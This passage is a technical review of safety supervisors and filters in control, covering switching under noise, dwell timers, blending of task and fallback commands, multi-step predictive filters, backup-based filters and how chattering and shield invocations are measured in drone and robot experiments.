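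The part of the proof that deals with noise shows only that the waiting time remains positive when the supervisor chooses a policy based on a noisy measurement. This rules out arbitrarily fast switching but not slow switching that continues forever, so it does not prove that the system reaches a target despite the noise.

The line example also violates the assumption about value functions, because its reward depends on the distance to the nearest target. In units of the reward's scaling constant, the exact value of policy 2 is about −0.23 at z = −1 and −0.32 at z = 0, although −1 is farther from that policy's target at +1. The value is lower at 0 because a run from there starts with the largest penalty between the targets, while a run from −1 starts with none. The experiment therefore tests the supervisor in a case the theorem doesn't cover.

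### Experiments on a line and in a plane

In the line experiment, errors of 0.3 that alternated every 0.05 s kept the point near zero under the highest-value rule. The predictive timer, with μ = 0.1 and δ_max = 0.5 s, brought the point to a target from every starting position that de Priester and Sanfelice tested. It also removed the short bursts of switching near −1.5 and 1.5.

Errors of this size could still cause endless switching despite the timer if they came at the worst moments. Suppose the point is at −0.245 and an error of +0.3 makes it appear at +0.055. The supervisor chooses policy 2 and waits 0.5 s. If the errors in the policy's own input average out, the point is then at +0.245. An error of −0.3 at that moment makes the supervisor choose policy 1, which takes the point back to −0.245 in another 0.5 s. The point can oscillate like this forever, with two switches per second. A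 waiting time of more than 0.62 s would prevent this, because the point would get more than 0.3 away from zero before the next decision.

The second experiment uses the plane with four targets and irregular boundaries between the policies' regions. The researchers added errors of 0.1 with opposite signs to the two coordinates and reversed both signs every 0.025 s. They compared three supervisors, with and without these errors:

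| Supervisor | Result |
|---|---|
| always selects the highest value | chattered and sometimes failed to reach a target |
| fixed waiting time of 0.5 s | reached a target from most starts, but could get trapped between regions |
| predictive timer, μ = 0.15 and δ_max = 0.5 s | reached a target from all starts tested |

The fixed timer's trapped runs stayed near (−0.25, 0.25) and (−0.25, −0.25), probably because the wait was too long for these irregular regions. In 0.5 s, each policy moves the point about 39% of the way to its target. This can take the point well into a region where another policy has the highest value, and that policy may then move it back. A minimum dwell time therefore limits the switching rate but doesn't ensure that the system reaches its goal. The predictive timer can end the wait as soon as another policy is sufficiently better.

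The paper shows individual trajectories and gives no switch counts or success rates over random starts. Only the value functions are learned in these experiments. The policies are simple formulas that move the simulated point directly towards a target, and the point has no inertia. The supervisor needs a model of the system to make its predictions, and the experiments do not test what happens when that model is wrong.

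The supervisor enforces no safety constraint. If the corridor's fallback were one of its policies, the supervisor could have to wait up to 0.5 s before selecting the fallback, while the task policy drove the vehicle half a metre towards the wall. A safety supervisor would need a separate rule that can interrupt the wait immediately. Those interruptions could come at any time, so the timer's lower bound on dwell times would no longer apply unless the supervisor also held the fallback for a minimum time after each interruption.

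## Blending the two controllers and looking further ahead

Hysteresis bands and waiting times space out the switches, but the command still jumps at each one. Blending removes the jump by sending the machine a weighted average of the two controllers' commands. Kaynama, Mitchell and colleagues add a blend in *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* to a supervisor that switches to its fallback only on the edge of a precomputed safe region made up of ellipsoids. Inside the region, the task policy may command anything the machine can execute, so it can drive the state straight back to the edge each time it regains control.

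With the blend, the command inside the region is

u = (1 − β)·u_task + β·u_fallback.

The weight β depends on a number φ that is 0 at the center of the current ellipsoid and 1 on its edge:

- β = 0 if φ < α,
- β = (φ − α)/(1 − α) if α ≤ φ < 1,
- β = 1 if φ ≥ 1.

The designer chooses α between 0 and 1. Since φ grows with the square of the distance from the center, the blend starts 80% of the way to the edge when α = 0.64. A larger α lets the task policy act alone over a larger region but makes the transition more abrupt.

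As the state approaches the edge, β approaches 1 and the blended command approaches the fallback command, so the command is continuous when the fallback takes over. It is also continuous when control returns, if the supervisor still uses the same ellipsoid. Blending does not remove jumps in the task policy's own command.

Kaynama and colleagues compare the blend with a hard switch in three situations:

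| Situation | Hard switch | Blend |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic, with the worst possible disturbance or none | no chattering, because the fallback moves the state along the surface | no chattering, because the state approaches the surface without reaching it |
| Rounding errors | mode and command probably chatter | chattering is far less likely |
| A disturbance that alternately pushes the state outwards and inwards | mode and command can chatter as fast as the disturbance alternates | the state still only approaches the surface |

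The comparison is based on reasoning rather than switch counts, and the paper calls the blend a heuristic. The reasoning about rounding errors is incomplete because the distance to the surface eventually becomes as small as the errors. The mode may then still chatter, but this does little harm because the command is nearly the same on both sides of the surface.

They also write that dwell-time rules and similar remedies do not preserve safety in their automaton. They give no proof, but such a rule can fail, as it did when the corridor vehicle hit the wall during a wait. The remark does not cover a holding time that applies only to the fallback.

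### A blend in the corridor

Suppose the corridor's blend starts at x = 0.8 and is complete at x = 0.9, so β = (x − 0.8)/0.1 in between. This is a boundary layer like the earlier one, but 0.1 m wide and entirely on the safe side of the line. The sideways velocity is 1 − 3β, which is zero at β = 1/3, the fallback's Filippov weight. The vehicle settles at x ≈ 0.833 and reproduces the sliding motion at 2/3 m/s without switching. The blend also removes the 4/3 m of sideways travel per second that a hysteresis band leaves unchanged.

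Sensor noise still affects the command. A sensor error of 0.03 m changes β by 0.3 and the sideways velocity by 0.9 m/s. The vehicle stays within 0.03 m of its resting line, but its actuators have to follow the fluctuations in the command.

The blend also interferes where the vehicle is safe. If the task policy drives parallel to the wall at x = 0.85, a supervisor with a threshold at 0.9 never intervenes. The blend gives the fallback half the weight there and pushes the vehicle away from the wall at 1 m/s, until it is back at x = 0.8. This prevents the vehicle from doing tasks such as inspecting the wall from 0.15 m away.

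If the fallback only stops the vehicle, the blend can end the task. With a fallback velocity of (0, 0), both components of the blended velocity equal 1 − β. A vehicle that enters the strip at x = 0.8 slows down over another 0.1 m sideways and 0.1 m forward, and comes to rest at x = 0.9. *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (2022) describes the same effect for a filter that blends a human operator's commands with a backup controller. Near the boundary the two commands balance and the drone stops, so the paper recommends a backup controller that moves the drone away from the boundary.

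*Safe Drone Flight with Time-Varying Backup Controllers* (2022) reports that this kind of filter kept a drone inside a permitted area at more than 100 km/h. It also warns that the filter can be too cautious along the boundary, and that several machines can deadlock when each blends in its own backup controller. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a blended filter for the VISTA F-16, operated by either a human or an AI.

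Averaging the two commands can also produce the wrong one. If the task policy steers 45 degrees to the left of an obstacle and the fallback steers 45 degrees to the right, equal weights send the vehicle straight at it. The vehicle won't necessarily crash, because the fallback has full weight at the edge of the safe region, but it may stop in front of the obstacle. If both controllers are continuous and memoryless, so is their blend, and the topological obstruction then guarantees that it fails from at least one starting point. Blending works best when the controllers differ in how far to go in one direction. When they take different routes, the supervisor has to select one and store that choice.

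### Oscillation without a jump

A continuous blend can still oscillate if the machine has inertia. Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, show this with an object on a line. The task policy accelerates it towards a limit at 1 unit and the fallback accelerates it away at 1 unit. The fallback's weight is

μ = e^(−ηh),

where η is a positive constant and h is the smallest distance to the limit that the object would reach if the fallback took over now. The blend is provably safe, because μ = 1 at h = 0 and only the fallback acts there. In their simulation, however, the object oscillated near the limit.

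A short calculation explains the oscillation. If the object is at distance d from the limit and approaches it at speed v, the fallback needs a distance of v²/2 to stop it, so h = d − v²/2. The blended acceleration towards the limit is 1 − 2μ, which is zero when the object is at rest at d = ln 2/η. Near this point, the acceleration changes in proportion to the position but depends on the speed only through v², which is tiny at low speeds, so the object behaves like a weight on a spring with almost no friction. With η = 10 in metres and seconds, it oscillates around a point 7 cm from the limit with a period of about 2 s, and the oscillations die out very slowly.

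Hobbs and colleagues recommended smoother filters to stop chatter. But as this example shows, a smooth command can still drive an oscillation if it responds too weakly to speed.

Van Wijk and colleagues choose the weight by optimization instead. At each moment their filter takes the smallest μ that keeps the safety margins along the fallback's predicted path from shrinking too fast. In the corridor, suppose the margin 0.9 − x may shrink each second by at most ten times its current value. The condition is then

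1 − 3μ ≤ 10·(0.9 − x).

With the original task policy, μ stays at zero up to x = 0.8 and rises to only 1/3 at x = 0.9. The vehicle approaches the line and again drives at 2/3 m/s. A task policy that drives parallel to the wall satisfies the condition with μ = 0, so the vehicle can inspect the wall from any distance down to the line. The fixed blend could not treat these two policies differently because its weight depends only on the state.

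In the simulation of the object on a line, the optimized weight removed the oscillation. Optimizing the weight takes more computation than using a fixed blend, because the filter must also predict how a change in the present state would alter the fallback's path.

### A filter that counts future corrections

A *predictive safety filter* plans a sequence of commands at every step and uses only the first. The plan must keep the machine within its limits despite bounded model errors and end in a set of states where a known controller can keep it safe. Among the plans that satisfy these constraints, the usual filter picks one whose first command u₀ is closest to the task policy's command π(x₀). Its objective is to minimize

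‖π(x₀) − u₀‖².

The filter postpones corrections because its one-step objective counts only the present step. Suppose it has to take 2 m/s off the commanded speed within the next four steps. It could make one correction of 2 m/s at the last step or four corrections of 0.5 m/s. The sum of squares is 4 for the single correction and 1 for the four small ones. At the first step, however, the objective is 0 if the filter waits and 0.25 if it starts correcting, so it waits. The late correction is large and may push the machine away from the limit. If it does, the filter passes the task policy's commands unchanged until the machine is back at the limit, and the cycle repeats.

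Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, include the next M corrections in the objective:

w(0)·‖π(x₀) − u₀‖² + … + w(M − 1)·‖π(x_(M−1)) − u_(M−1)‖².

The weights w can decrease for later steps, and in the experiments each was 0.85 times the one before. M = 1 gives the usual filter. The safety guarantee is the same for every M because it does not depend on the objective. If a safe plan exists at one step, the filter can form a safe plan for the next by dropping the first command and appending one from the known safe controller.

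The filter has to predict what the task policy will command in future states, so it runs the policy on a model of the machine. This works for a neural network but not for a human pilot, whom the filter cannot query in advance. The simulation also assumes that the filter does not intervene. Once it does, the machine leaves the simulated path and the predicted commands become less accurate.

#### Measuring chattering

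Earlier work on these filters had described chattering only in words, according to Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues. They propose four measures:

- the *input-rate norm*, the square root of the sum of ((u_k − u_(k−1))/δt)² over all steps, where δt is the length of a step
- the total size of the corrections, also as the square root of a sum of squares
- the largest single correction
- the number of steps with a correction larger than a set fraction of the command, 10% in the experiments

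The input-rate norm is proportional to the size of the jumps but only to the square root of their number, so a fall in the norm can reflect fewer jumps, smaller jumps or both. In the corridor with a decision every 0.01 s, hysteresis with a return threshold of 0.8 reduced the switching rate from 67 to 11 per second, a factor of six. The jumps stayed equally large, so the norm fell by a factor of only about 2.4.

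#### The cartpole and the drone

In the published simulations, the cart of the cartpole had to follow a back-and-forth reference motion while keeping the pole within 9.2 degrees of vertical. The researchers tested two learned policies and a *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR), a standard controller calculated from a model. For each controller, they selected ten starting states from which it broke the limits at least five times without a filter, and from which the one-step filter could prevent these violations. The results therefore describe cases in which a filter has to intervene repeatedly, rather than typical operation.

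Compared with the one-step filter, the multi-step filter reduced the input-rate norm by up to 73%, the total size of the corrections by up to 25% and the largest correction by up to 52%. The filter's model was very accurate in these runs, so model error does not explain the one-step filter's chattering. Solving the optimization took about 7% longer with M = 2, 22% longer with M = 5 and 60% longer with M = 10.

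They then flew a small Crazyflie quadrotor along a line, with a reference motion that went twice as far as the position limit allowed. They tested each filter in five flights of 497 steps, at 25 decisions per second. The comparison included a one-step filter with an added penalty on changes in the command.

| Filter | Input-rate norm (m/s) | Total size of corrections (m) | Largest correction (m) | Number of corrections |
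|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 30.26 | 2.96 | 0.46 | 76 |
| M = 2 | 23.21 | 2.89 | 0.45 | 81 |
| M = 5 | 13.69 | 2.51 | 0.42 | 175 |
| M = 10 | 6.18 | 2.03 | 0.30 | 194 |
| One-step with change penalty | 15.86 | 2.67 | 0.44 | 299 |

With M = 10, the drone's peak-to-peak oscillation near the limit shrank from 16.3 to 3.6 cm, and the typical change in the commanded target position from one step to the next fell from about 5.4 to 1.1 cm. The filter achieved this by intervening earlier and more often, in 39% of the steps instead of 15%, so choosing the filter with the fewest interventions would have meant choosing the one that chattered most.

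The penalty on command changes also reduced the chattering, but it altered commands that were already safe. When the simulated cartpole had to follow a fast but safe reference motion, the one-step and multi-step filters did not change the controller's commands, while the filter with the penalty caused deviations from the reference.

The drone flights are good evidence that a longer horizon reduces this kind of oscillation on a real machine. However, they tested only one simple motion, and the controller was an LQR rather than a learned policy. The results give only averages over the five flights and omit tracking errors.

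#### Training the policy with the filter

A year later, the same group used the filter with M = 2 in *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) and reported that this reduced chattering for every training method. They gave no one-step results for comparison, so the paper supports the earlier finding but does not independently replicate it.

They mainly asked whether training can make the policy easier to filter. They trained PPO policies to fly a drone with the filter in place, started every training run from a state the filter could keep safe, and subtracted the squared correction from the reward, multiplied by a penalty weight α (unrelated to the blending parameter). For comparison, they trained policies without the filter, with or without a penalty for breaking the limits. Each policy then flew a real Crazyflie in a figure eight five times. The return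 measures how closely the drone followed the path, with a maximum of 375.

| Training | Return | Input-rate norm |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 263.5 | 237.3 |
| No filter, penalty for breaking limits | 311.7 | 143.8 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 314.2 | 234.8 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 316.1 | 199.9 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 305.5 | 154.0 |

A large penalty on corrections lowered the input-rate norm by 35% compared with the plainest training. But the smoothest flights came from the policy trained without the filter and with a penalty for breaking the limits. Chattering therefore seems to depend mainly on how strongly training discourages the policy from heading for the limits, and less on whether the filter was used. The filter helped more clearly during training, when it greatly reduced the number of steps that broke the limits.

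Training with the filter can also make the policy depend on it. In simulation, policies trained with α = 1 had an average return of 214 with the filter and 31 without it. With α = 10, the return was about 211 in both cases, so a larger penalty on corrections reduced this dependence.

### Three filters that rely on a backup policy

The predictive filter searches for a new safe plan at every step. Other filters simulate a fixed fallback, usually under the name "backup policy", and use the result to decide whether the task policy's command is acceptable. *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, a review from April 2026, compares three of them:

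| Filter | What it calculates | What it sends to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | the safe command closest to the task policy's, given the fallback's predicted path | a continuous correction |
| Model predictive shielding | whether the fallback could still recover after one more step of the task policy | the task policy's command or the fallback's |
| gatekeeper | the longest time the task policy can run before the fallback must take over | the task policy's command or the fallback's |

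The backup barrier filter uses the fallback only to work out which commands are safe. It never has to execute the fallback and has no modes to alternate between, but its command can still chatter. In a simulation from *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions*, an ordinary barrier filter became inactive for the same reason as the filter that Brunke and colleagues simulated. It produced a rapidly alternating command and broke the safety limit. A filter with several barrier functions avoided both problems.

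*Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints* (2023) combines correction with blending. Its controller normally makes the smallest safe correction, but moves continuously to the backup command if the safety margin becomes small or the correction problem comes close to having no solution.

Model predictive shielding and gatekeeper make a binary choice between the task policy and the fallback, as the corridor's supervisor does. They differ when the fallback cannot recover after one more step but could recover later. In the review's example, a robot is in a narrow hallway with a side pocket, and an obstacle as wide as the hallway passes repeatedly. The fallback drives to the pocket and the task policy drives to the goal. Model predictive shielding checks only whether the robot could still retreat after the next 0.1 s, while gatekeeper looks up to 10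 s ahead and also accepts a plan in which the robot continues and becomes safe further on.

| Result (average of five runs) | Backup barrier | Model predictive shielding | gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway: time with the task policy's command unchanged | 28.8% | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Hallway: reached the goal | no | no | yes |
| Highway: time with the task policy's command unchanged | 60.8% | 67.5% | 100% |

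In the hallway, the first two filters repeatedly sent the robot back to the pocket. With gatekeeper, the robot waited there until the obstacle had passed once, then continued to the goal. The review also proves that gatekeeper accepts the task policy's command whenever model predictive shielding does, provided that gatekeeper's search covers at least one decision period.

The review did not measure how often the controller switched. It must never have switched on the highway, where gatekeeper never intervened, but the number of switches cannot be worked out from the other percentages.

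gatekeeper's longer search does not help in the corridor. The fallback can always recover from an earlier point if it can recover from a later one closer to the wall, so the first step alone determines whether any longer run is acceptable. With a new check every 0.01 s and the limit at x = 0.9, both filters repeat the pattern of two task steps and one fallback step, with about 67 switches per second.

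The timing of the searches can slow the switching. Between searches, gatekeeper counts down the time it has certified. If that time runs out, the fallback has control until the next search. Since control can return to the task policy only at a search, searching every 0.1 s allows at most ten returns per second, or about 20 switches. This limits the average switching rate but sets no minimum dwell time, because the certified time can run out just before a search and leave the fallback in control only briefly.

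### Interventions and switches

A common measure for shields is how often they are invoked. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report that their method invokes the shield 76% less often than standard model predictive shielding. When the task policy's command fails the safety check, their shield first searches for a safe sequence of actions that also makes progress towards the goal. It uses the fallback only if this search fails. The task policy learns from the planned actions and receives a penalty each time it triggers the shield.

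They tested the method on simulated navigation tasks, some of which required an agent to pass through gaps in rotating walls. In the hardest of these, where the agent controls its own acceleration, their shield acted an average of 24.2 times per episode, compared with 239.8 for the standard shield. The standard shield repeatedly pushed the agent back from the first gap, and most of its agents never got past it. Across all tasks with moving obstacles, the paper's results table lists averages of 21.3 for their shield and 90.4 for the standard one, which gives the reported 76% reduction. The paper's text instead lists 24.7 and 124.1.

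The invocation count rises by one at each step where the check fails. One intervention of 100 steps therefore counts as 100 invocations but involves only two switches, one to the shield and one back. Ten interventions of one step each count as 10 invocations but involve 20 switches, which is 90% fewer invocations and ten times as many switches.

The same difference appears in the corridor. With a decision every 0.01 s, the fallback acts in one third of the steps, or 33 per second, whether the return threshold is 0.9 or 0.8, but the switching rate is 67 per second in one case and 11 in the other.

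An average of 24.2 invocations could mean up to about 48 switches per episode, while an average of 239.8 could mean as few as two. Given the repeated retreats from the gap, the standard shield probably switched more often, but the experiment did not count switches. Comparing the methods would require recording every change of controller and the time between changes.

Even a count of controller changes could miss some of the oscillation. The planning shield calculates a new plan at every step and executes only the first action. One of the paper's illustrations shows two routes with nearly equal rewards, one to the left of an obstacle and one to the right. If small errors in the estimated rewards change which route ranks higher from step to step, the agent may alternate between steering left and right while the shield stays in control.
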